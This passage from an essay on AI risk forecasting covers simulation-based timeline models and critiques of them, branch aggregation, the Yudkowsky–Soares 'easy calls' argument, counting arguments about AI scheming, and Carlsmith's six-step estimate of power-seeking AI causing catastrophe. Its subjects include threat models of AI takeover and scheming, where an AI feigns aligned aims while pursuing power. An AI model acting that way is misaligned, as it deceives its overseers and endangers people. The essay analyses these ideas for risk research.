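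The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) was an early attempt to do this for AI risk as a whole. Its researchers mapped the main disputes about AI risk as linked questions, such as how advanced AI will arrive, how suddenly it will improve and whether people will be able to control it. In each run of a model of this kind, the computer draws answers to the uncertain questions and works out what they imply for the questions that depend on them. It then counts how often the runs end in catastrophe. MTAIR mainly produced the map and left most of the numbers for experts to supply later, though they have few data on such questions.

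Models of AI timelines cover much less and can use more data. One is *Timelines Forecast*, which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published with the forecasting company FutureSearch alongside the AI 2027 scenario. It estimates when a leading company will have a *superhuman coder*. This AI system would do the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and would be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

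Their simpler method extends METR's trend in the length of task that AI systems can complete, known as the *time horizon*. Each run draws these inputs:

- the time horizon a superhuman coder needs (Lifland's median was ten years of human work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years)
- the time the horizon takes to double (median 4.5 months)
- whether doublings keep the same pace, speed up or slow down
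- the extra time needed to make the system fast and cheap enough
- how far companies' internal systems are ahead of public ones

The program then calculates the arrival date. Going from 15 minutes, the starting point in every run, to ten working years takes about 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they take 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 37 months. The program adjusts the result for the other inputs and for AI systems speeding up AI research before that date. Thousands of runs produce a distribution of dates, and with Lifland's inputs the median was August 2027.

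Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second method. It draws a date by which AI systems will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. It then draws the number of months needed to close each remaining gap, such as handling large codebases or working without clear feedback. It adds these months to the date and again allows for AI speeding up the work. Lifland's median with this method was December 2028, and the median from FutureSearch's forecasters was 2032.

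Simulation can show when a scenario built from the middle value at every step underestimates the total time. Lifland's estimate for the cost and speed gap had a median of about seven months and an 80% range from one month to 48. Suppose, as a simplification, that two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 7 or 48 months. Adding the middle values gives 14 months. But at least one gap takes 48 months in five of the nine equally likely combinations, so the total is more likely than not to be 49 months or longer.

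### A physicist checks the code

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the equations and code. The most serious objection concerns the runs in which doublings speed up. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even infinitely many of them take a finite time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

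The time horizon therefore reaches infinity after 45 months, regardless of where it starts or what horizon a superhuman coder needs. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland gave this curve a 45% chance and Jurkovic gave it 40%. Neither put any uncertainty on the 10%, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

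titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. They matched the data about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other reached a time horizon of only a few months. Running the model more often can't show which curve is right, because the program takes the curve as given.

Another test ran the model backwards. The model's formula for how AI speeds up AI research implied that progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated the effect of AI tools at 3–30%. This is a good test because it needs no knowledge of the future, and modelers could run it before publishing.

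Two other problems were in how the forecast was presented. Lifland and Jurkovic described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the code never used the curve. The forecasters instead entered their own date ranges, which Lifland said the curve had influenced. titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the AI 2027 forecast did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that the graph was unrepresentative.

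Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that several of these criticisms were right, promised corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they defended the main conclusion. A revised version of the model, which Lifland had prepared before the critique appeared, estimated a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. They also defended accelerating growth, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They said that data cannot yet settle such questions, so a forecaster has to use judgement or leave out something important.

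They are right that leaving a factor out is also a guess, usually that its effect is zero. But titotal was right that eleven data points can't support so many free parameters. Lifland accepted that having so many was a reason to distrust the forecast, and that he had probably unintentionally tuned some of them towards his existing beliefs. The simulated distribution is therefore mostly a careful calculation of what the forecasters' judgements imply. It helps them to be consistent and lets a critic find the 10%, but it provides little independent evidence for 2027.

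titotal did this kind of scrutiny as a spare-time project, but Sarma and colleagues recommend making it routine, through institutions independent of the organisations whose futures they forecast.

### Did the model produce the scenario?

According to Kokotajlo, who went back over the history with Lifland, the team wrote AI 2027 and its supporting research in parallel. They first chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which he based on general arguments about training AI agents and a very crude version of what became the second method. Some readers assumed instead that the scenario described a typical run.

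The finished model, together with new evidence, later moved his median to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by a year but decided it wasn't worth the work because the implications would hardly change. Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible. They did use their forecast of computing power directly in the story.

The timelines model therefore served mainly as a check on a date the team had already chosen. The check was weak because the same people chose the model's inputs, but the results could still have contradicted that date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) now explains that 2027 was the team's single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because AGI can't arrive before today but could take many decades, which gives the distribution of arrival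 dates a long tail.

### Errors that more runs leave in place

The modellers published enough detail to compare sampling error with other errors. Lifland and Jurkovic give the first three figures below. The last comes from *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes a replacement model by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027.

| Source of the difference | Size of the difference in the median date |
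|---|---|
| Chance variation with 5,000 runs | 1–2 months |
| A mistake in the code for AI speeding up research | about 9 months |
| Lifland's revisions to the time-horizon method, May 2025 | 18 months |
| The change to the AI Futures Model, December 2025 | about 5 years |

Running the first model 20,000 times instead of 5,000 would have halved the first figure and left the other three unchanged. More runs could not have reduced the error from the coding mistake, for example, because every run contained it. AI halfway to a superhuman coder was supposed to multiply the pace of research by 1.87 in a typical case, but the program used 3.06.

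The AI Futures Model samples values for parameters such as how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how fast AI systems improve at *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. It then computes a feedback loop over time, in which better AI automates more of the research that produces better AI, within limits set by computing power. It outputs dates for several milestones, including an *automated coder*, which can replace a company's whole coding staff, and a *superhuman AI researcher*, which makes the company's human researchers obsolete too.

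With Lifland's inputs, the new model gave a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the date for which the old time-horizon method had given 50%. Largely the same people built both models. The difference is much larger than the sampling error for a probability from 5,000 runs, which has a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points. The AI Futures Project attributed the change more to better modelling than to new evidence, especially to a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding.

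Because a simulation produces whole trajectories, its users can also look for connections between questions. In 17% of all runs, AI systems' improving research taste would by itself make progress accelerate at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model. Among runs with a superhuman coder in 2027, the share was 35%. But the modellers had built in part of this connection by sampling some inputs jointly. Kokotajlo himself doubted the connection because a later start would leave more computing power available for a sudden acceleration. The simulation can show how strong a connection its assumptions imply, but that isn't evidence that the connection exists.

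METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests how much the complexity of the AI Futures Model matters. It counts 33 parameters in that model. Changing just one, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model samples values for eight parameters, computes how software improves and what share of AI research tasks AI can automate, and reports when that share reaches 99%. The median year was 2032.

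METR took this as a sign that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification, and they do seem robust to removing equations. But METR built the simpler model from the larger one and took its inputs largely from other timelines models and from asking around, so the two models could easily share the same mistakes.

### The 2026 versions

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the forecasts again based on new data and revised inputs, moving Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

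In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made the model rely less on time horizons. The model now estimated the capability needed for an automated coder in three ways: from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and the program mixed the resulting distributions using those weights. The methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found encouraging, though they acknowledged that they might have chosen inputs that favoured their existing views.

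One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%. To apply this judgement to later milestones, Halstead reweighted the existing runs. In round numbers, a run with an automated coder before 2030 would count as 60/70, or 0.86, of a run. A run with one between 2030 and 2035 would keep its full weight, and a run with a later one would count double. Importance sampling makes the same correction, except that here the "true" probabilities are a forecaster's opinion.

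The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Even a million runs would therefore contain no future in which governments agree to slow AI down, and the forecast dates apply only to the branch without a slowdown.

Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive of the group's.

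In response, they kept the model but discarded every run that did not match the estimate. Counting outcomes among the remaining runs gives a conditional probability. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. It moved later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. After also considering several simpler extrapolations, all the forecasters expected this milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

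Filtering can greatly reduce the number of usable runs. If 4% of 10,000 runs pass the filter, 400 remain, and the standard error on a probability near 50% rises from 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. More runs can fix that, but it is harder to know whether to trust the ones that remain. Filtering selects runs with better inputs if the equations are right and only the inputs were uncertain, but if the equations are wrong, the remaining runs may match the evidence for the wrong reasons. In most of these runs, AI systems already have unusually good research taste by September 2026, typically equal to that of a median human researcher. Researchers could test whether that is true. Lifland and colleagues considered both faulty inputs and faulty modelling as explanations for the failed forecast, but could not reach a strong conclusion.

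If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the April 2025 model will have predicted the date more accurately than the repaired December 2025 version. titotal's objections to the April model's code and equations would still be correct, because a faulty model can give an accurate date when its errors happen to offset something it left out.

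## Estimating a whole branch from its general features

A forecaster who uses abstract aggregation doesn't need a simulation's thousands of trajectories. They divide the possible futures into branches, estimate the probability of the outcome within each branch, and add up these estimates, weighting each by the probability of its branch:

P(C) = P(branch 1) × P(C given branch 1) + P(branch 2) × P(C given branch 2) + …

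In the three-question model, the 15.5% probability of an incident (C) came from a sum over the branches with and without automated AI research (A). Stratified sampling combines its groups with the same sum. To estimate consequences, the forecaster replaces the probability of C in each branch with the average harm or benefit in that branch.

Every future has to fall into exactly one branch. Suppose someone adds the incidents that come with automated research (13%) to those that come with an international agreement (1.25%). The total of 14.25% is wrong because it double-counts incidents that come with both and leaves out those that come with neither.

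### Where the numbers for a branch come from

A forecaster can reason from general causes, as Shah does with his incomplete possible worlds. For example, automated research might leave people less time to check each new system, which would make incidents more likely. The forecaster can also get a number from a trend, such as by extending METR's time-horizon line without describing what happens in the years it covers. Or they can count comparable past cases, such as how often governments have agreed to limit a technology that gave them a military advantage.

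Good past cases are usually the best evidence, but advanced AI has few. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* that if he had seen how things turned out on a hundred planets in roughly our situation, he would talk about those instead. A forecaster has to use looser comparisons, such as nuclear weapons or the Industrial Revolution. These suggest different outcomes, and choosing between them requires first deciding which features of AI matter.

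### When grouping loses nothing

Grouping is harmless when the differences inside a branch have no effect on the outcome. In the model's branch without automated research, an incident has a 5% chance with or without an agreement, so a forecaster can ignore agreements there. In the branch with automated research, the 26% chance is an average of 10% with an agreement and 30% without one.

For systems that change over time, the mathematicians John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell gave an exact condition in their 1960 textbook *Finite Markov Chains*. A *Markov chain* is a system that moves between states in steps, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Suppose someone sorts the states into groups and wants to track only the group. The chain is *lumpable* if the groups themselves behave as a Markov chain, wherever the system starts. This is true exactly when every state in a group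 has the same total probability of moving to each other group. In symbols, for any two states s and s′ in the same group, and for every other group H:

sum of p(s → t) over all t in H = sum of p(s′ → t) over all t in H

Movements within a group don't matter.

In this example with invented numbers, half of all international agreements are fragile, with a 20% chance of collapsing each year, and half are firm, with a 5% chance. No agreement changes type, and none returns after a collapse. A forecaster who treats them all alike sees 12.5% collapse in the first year and concludes that about 26% (0.875^10) will last ten years, but the true figure is 35%. The fragile agreements mostly collapse early, so firm ones make up a growing share of the survivors. By the eleventh year, the survivors' average risk of collapse has dropped to 7.3%, although no individual agreement has become safer.

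If fragile and firm agreements had the same yearly risk, the forecaster could safely treat them as one group, even if agreements often switched from one type to the other.

### How an estimate goes stale

The 26% in the three-question model assumes that an agreement has a 20% chance once AI systems have automated research. Suppose diplomacy goes well and this chance rises to 60%. The probability of an incident given A becomes:

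0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%

An agreement is as effective as before and a world without one is as dangerous; only the share of scenarios in the branch that have an agreement has changed. A forecaster who arrived at 26% by thinking about automated research in general, without considering agreements, would have no reason to revise that estimate. Estimates from past cases have the same weakness, because they reflect the mix of conditions that existed at the time.

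The forecaster can avoid this by splitting the branch and keeping the 10% and the 30% as separate estimates. News about diplomacy then changes only their weights. But splitting on every question would again produce millions of trajectories, so it makes sense to split only where the answer greatly affects the outcome and its probability is uncertain or likely to change.

Even without knowing the mix, the forecaster can say that the risk given A lies between 10% and 30%, since an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers averaged. If the two risks were 94% and 96%, the forecaster would hardly need to know about agreements to predict an incident.

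### Predicting the endpoint without the path

The best argument for aggregation is that the outcome of some branches can be predicted without knowing the timing or the steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task) with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They don't claim to know when or how this would happen.

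Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it falls into hot water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Similarly, a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, even though nobody knows which numbers will come up. In such cases, they write, "we know where almost all paths lead". Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes easy calls as predictions about the equilibrium a system reaches whatever path it takes.

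Yudkowsky and Soares give another example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the book's online supplement. They write that they could not predict the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but could easily predict that it would beat them.

The book also contains a detailed story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, also in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the story because it was plausible and easy to write. They sketch other ways it could have begun, including a breakthrough in how AI systems learn, a stall of several years before a new algorithm arrives, and slow progress with no breakthrough. Any one of these is likely to be wrong in its details, but they think that doesn't matter: "When almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable."

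They add that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing, but they lacked the time and space. A hundred stories written to end in ruin would show that ruin can happen in many ways, but not that there are few ways to avoid it. A hundred futures drawn at random would be much better evidence. If all of them ended in ruin, the chance of survival would probably be below about 3%, assuming the probabilities used to draw them were sound.

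Yudkowsky and Soares also invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. This is a good exercise, but it can't settle the dispute, because people disagree about what is realistic. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their case rests on the general arguments in the first part of the book, and that their own story only illustrates them.

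### What makes the ice melt

If 20 grams of ice at 0 °C is put into 200 grams of water at 80 °C, in a glass that loses no heat, the ice melts and the water settles at about 65 °C. Melting the ice takes about 6,700 joules, which cools the water by 8 °C, and mixing with the meltwater cools it the rest of the way. The calculation needs only the masses, the temperatures and two measured constants. The paths the molecules take don't change the total energy, and there are so many molecules (more than 10^24) that the chance of their staying arranged as ice is negligible.

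The same calculation shows when the ice will not melt completely. If the water starts at 5 °C, it can give up only about 4,200 joules before it reaches freezing point, enough to melt about 12.5 of the 20 grams. The prediction is easy because physicists know which general feature decides the outcome and how much of it is enough. They have also tested the theory on many other glasses of water.

For AI, "superintelligence built with present methods" would have to play the part of "hot water". Adler breaks the case into three claims, all of which must hold:

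- The superintelligence will have goals its makers did not intend.
- It will achieve those goals best in a world without thriving humans.
- It will be capable enough to bring that world about, whatever reasonable precautions people have taken.

The endpoint would be easy to predict only if these claims held in nearly all of the branch, whether progress is sudden or slow, whether one company leads or several do, and whether or not governments step in.

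The chess example supports the third claim much better than the other two. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win because everybody knows its programmers built it to win. The supplement says only that a smarter AI is more likely to reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". Someone who doesn't know the destination can't tell from this whether people will survive.

Another page of the supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, has a clearer example of different methods leading to the same result. A system that learns to predict the view from a webcam pointed at the sky will predict blue, grey or dark, and never plaid, almost regardless of the technology used to build it. But training corrects every such system by comparing its predictions with the real sky. There is no such simple check on a system's goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares stress how unpredictable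 those goals are.

### Where critics divide the branch

Quirk finds the physics comparison a good starting point but thinks it suggests a confidence close to that of natural law. He agrees that AI will greatly exceed human minds and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. He is less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it would fail to serve its creators. He also looked for failures among the book's easy calls and found one. In 1972 a flight attendant, Vesna Vulović, survived a fall of about ten kilometres after her airliner broke up in the air. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story as a reason for hope. Her survival hardly counts against the method, since everyone else on board died, but it does show that "almost all paths" allows for exceptions.

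In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. Each question divides the branch into parts where the risk could be very different. For example, companies might use today's AI to make the next generation safer, or a new superintelligence might face billions of other capable AI systems. In the story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague. Kraus finds it implausible that the world would stay so passive as AI reached that level.

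Yudkowsky and Soares reply to much of this by distinguishing the time before an AI can kill everyone, when people can test their ideas, from the time after, when the ideas have to work on the first try. If that gap is real, many different paths before it lead to the same difficult moment. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, deny in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the gap is so sharp. They expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can find and correct faults. They note that Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet can't take over the world.

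This disagreement matters more than most of the others because it determines whether the differences between paths still affect the outcome. If the gap is sharp, the success of safety methods in ten earlier generations may be little evidence that they will work in the eleventh. If the transition is gradual, a world that has spent years correcting faults should have better odds than one that hasn't, and a single estimate for both would hide the difference. Nobody has shown that the transition must be sharp or that it must be gradual.

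Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their premise by defining intelligence as predicting and steering the world, because any sufficiently intelligent system then becomes one that shapes the world. A narrow definition of a branch can make its endpoint easier to predict, but the forecaster must then also estimate how likely the future is to fall into that branch. If companies could build systems that understand a great deal but steer very little, a confident estimate about systems that do steer would not apply to them.

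The form of the argument is sound, but the evidence that all parts of the branch lead to the same outcome is much weaker than it is for ice. The critics have not shown that superintelligence would be safe either. Yudkowsky and Soares's more modest claim, that "it's not an easy call that everything is going to be fine", survives all these objections.

### Why counting outcomes settles little

One might still try to show by counting that most of the branch ends badly. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI's mature preferences are almost impossible to predict and yet "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the usual reasoning behind such claims. Of the vast number of possible goals, only a tiny fraction are compatible with human survival. Without a good reason to expect training to favour those goals, an AI will probably end up with different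 ones.

Counting outcomes gives a probability only when the outcomes are equally likely. In the three-question model, four of the eight trajectories contain an incident, so equal weights give a 50% chance. Someone could instead list three outcomes: no incident, an incident with automated research, and an incident without it. Equal weights would then give 67%. The true figure is 15.5%.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle from geometry, to illustrate the problem. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

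| How to choose the chord | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Choose two random points on the circle and join them | 1/3 |
| Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Choose a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method treats all its possibilities equally and seems fair, but the question has no answer until someone says how the chord is chosen. The problem doesn't arise for lottery tickets, because the organisers build their machines to make every number equally likely, or for ice, because physicists have a well-tested rule for which arrangements of molecules to weight equally. It does arise for the goals of AI systems, because nobody has such a rule for them.

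In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack a specific counting argument about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had written that a schemer could have a very wide range of goals and still do well in training, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific ones. The argument is that there are "more" schemers in this sense, so, other things equal, training should produce one.

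Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning fails for ordinary learning. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, so the network could fit all the examples and still give almost any answers to the rest. Functions that fit the examples but get other sums wrong vastly outnumber those that add correctly. Going by that count, we would expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new sums, but in practice such networks learn to add.

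A network can also fit its training examples and do badly on everything else. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this, and they scored below 53% on a new test where guessing would give 50%. Networks trained the ordinary way reached 98.5%. Ordinary training evidently does not produce a random sample of the networks that fit the data.

segyges, in *Counting arguments and AI*, draws a parallel with creationist arguments that evolution could never find a working organism among so many useless ones. Things that work tend to resemble other things that work. Human hands and feet have much the same bones in different arrangements, and the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike. A process that modifies earlier successes can therefore reach places that a random search would almost never find.

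Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but replied that it covered only part of his case. Counting arguments assume that one can ignore the path training takes through the possible models, and his report also gives arguments for scheming that do not assume this. He also had a looser version of the counting argument, which holds that if there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answered that people once made the same argument about networks memorising their training examples.

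Defenders can also argue that the addition example counts the wrong things. Philosopher Michael Huemer proposed giving equal weight only to the possibilities that are most fundamental in explaining the outcome. If an AI has a distinct goal that drives its behaviour, one might count goals instead of behaviours. Belrose and Pope reject both the proposal and this picture of AI. They think a network learns many habits suited to particular situations and people then describe the pattern as a goal, which would mean there are no separate goals to count.

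A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* suggested counting the possible settings of a huge neural network's internal numbers, and argued that only a vanishing fraction of the settings that produce a superintelligence would produce a friendly one. The commenter thought almost any reasonable way of counting would give this result unless someone deliberately added a lot of specific information. The author found this a more reasonable starting point but applied the same argument to animals. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Yet real animals that intelligent very often have legs, because evolution selects for them.

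The commenter, who defends counting arguments, put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at around 1 in 10^9999. They raised it to about 20% for a network that begins by learning from human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. These were the first numbers that came to mind, offered only to show the idea. But the whole increase came from beliefs about training, so the count had little effect on the final estimate.

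By the end, the two agreed that counting provides some evidence. The commenter compared it to a suspicious-looking mole, which is a reason to see a doctor but not a diagnosis. The author accepted this, and added that the evidence weakens as the counted space gets further from how people actually train AI. That seems right. Counting is a good answer to someone who assumes that a powerful AI will be friendly by default, but it can't give the probability that a trained AI will be hostile. Barnett and colleagues make the point with a coworker who brings cookies to the office. Most conceivable motives for sharing cookies may not be generous, but people who know something about coworkers don't start by counting motives.

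### Social responses as branching points

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues against the common practice of defining branches by technology and treating society's reaction as a consequence. He criticises scenarios of *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems take over their roles, without any sudden takeover. He focuses mainly on those by Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025). He thinks these scenarios describe feedback that makes the danger worse but neglect feedback that might stop it, so they show society sliding towards disaster with little opposition.

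A related model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources, so it covers only one branch, as do the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts. Jedlička doubts that this branch is likely.

He describes several ways the same technology could lead to different futures. People act on their beliefs about AI whether or not those beliefs are true, just as customers can ruin a sound bank if enough of them withdraw their money because of a false rumour. Those who lose work or control may organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811–1812, while those whose jobs depend on AI companies may organise to defend the companies. People may become attached to AI companions or resent them as a threat to their freedom. Early decisions can be hard to undo, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks.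 The United States, the European Union and China have such different institutions that AI will probably spread differently in each.

Jedlička goes furthest with his idea of a *social singularity*. A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold in AI development, often an explosion of machine intelligence. A social singularity is an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect that threshold. It could come first, and it could delay or prevent the technology. This is another way AI differs from a glass of water, where predictions have no effect on how fast the ice melts.

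All this makes any particular smooth path less likely, but Jedlička sometimes moves too quickly from there to the conclusion that the endpoint is less likely too. That doesn't follow, because paths can branch many times and still end in the same place. He reports that Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to hold back a potential revolution. If it did, futures with and without mass protest could both end in disempowerment. Jedlička accepts that some paths may end there, and that a government that suppresses an uprising may come out stronger. To lower the estimate for the whole branch, he would need to show that resistance is reasonably likely and that it often succeeds.

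He doesn't attempt this. He offers his historical cases as aids to thought, not as a sample to count, and says he hasn't turned the mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios. But he does identify the public's reaction as something on which forecasters should probably split their branches. In the three-question model, fear of automated research might raise the chance of an agreement from 20% to 60%, and so lower the risk of an incident from 26% to 18%. A backlash that made governments distrust one another could instead push the risk towards 30%. A forecaster who treats the public's reaction as a fixed side effect of the technology would give the same estimate in both cases.

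## Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps

The most common use of abstract aggregation in AI risk is to split a disaster into steps and multiply their probabilities. The forecaster estimates how likely AI is to become powerful enough to be dangerous, then estimates the probability of each later step, up to the disaster itself, assuming all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that every step happens (the *chain rule*), just as multiplying the probabilities along a trajectory gives the probability of that trajectory.

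The chain rule is exact, but a forecaster can apply it to the wrong numbers or the wrong steps. In the three-question model, the probability of automated research, then no agreement, then an incident is 12%. A forecaster who used that figure for the probability of *any* incident would underestimate it. The correct figure in the model is 15.5%, because some incidents happen without automated research or despite an agreement.

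### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He asked how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an *existential catastrophe*, roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He considered only what the table calls strategic AI, meaning systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion.

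| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Strategic AI that won't seek power is much harder to build than strategic AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
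| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He put the probability of alignment difficulty (step 3) at only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many faults before release. He thought smaller incidents would probably give some warning before damage reached a trillion dollars. Even that is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than losing control of the world.

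In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. His original estimate of 5% was already uncertain. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and entering low or high values for every step gave results from about 1% to 40%.

Forecasters who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 would now put the first step close to 100%. If the first two steps were certain and the other four kept their 2021 values, the product would be about 10%. But those four values may also need to change. Carlsmith counted the decades before 2070 as time for safety research, so if advanced AI arrives much earlier, his 40% for alignment difficulty should probably be higher.

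### Where other forecasters disagree

Twelve reviewers, including Kokotajlo, Soares and the philosopher David Thorstad, gave their own estimates. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records, to estimate the probabilities of the same steps. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their answers.

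| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic AI possible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the steps | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
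| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The reviewers' totals ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to more than 77% from Soares, so the method does not make people agree, but it does show which steps they disagree about. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, giving them a joint probability of 42% against his 21%. They differed from him mainly in expecting people to prevent very costly failures or recover from them. A good argument about recovery could change their total severalfold, while an argument about incentives would hardly change it.

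Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to their 40% for the last step, because whether disempowerment is an existential catastrophe is largely an ethical question. Using his 95% instead would raise their product only from 0.2% to 0.5%. He became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not move far towards theirs.

The superforecasters also answered a shorter pair of questions. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, twelve times the product of their probabilities for the six steps. The later deadline must account for some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

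More recent personal estimates can look very exact. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) laid out his assumptions so that readers could challenge them, and said he was not confident of the answer. His figure is best read as tentative despite its two decimal places, given that Carlsmith's total could change tenfold with his mood.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance of passing each. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

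In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this forecast to describe three errors that make such products too small. One is failing to condition fully on the earlier steps. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage may be much stronger than he looked. If passing it raises the other five probabilities to 80%, the product is 0.5 × 0.8^5, or 16%, about ten times as high. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should condition on earlier steps adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

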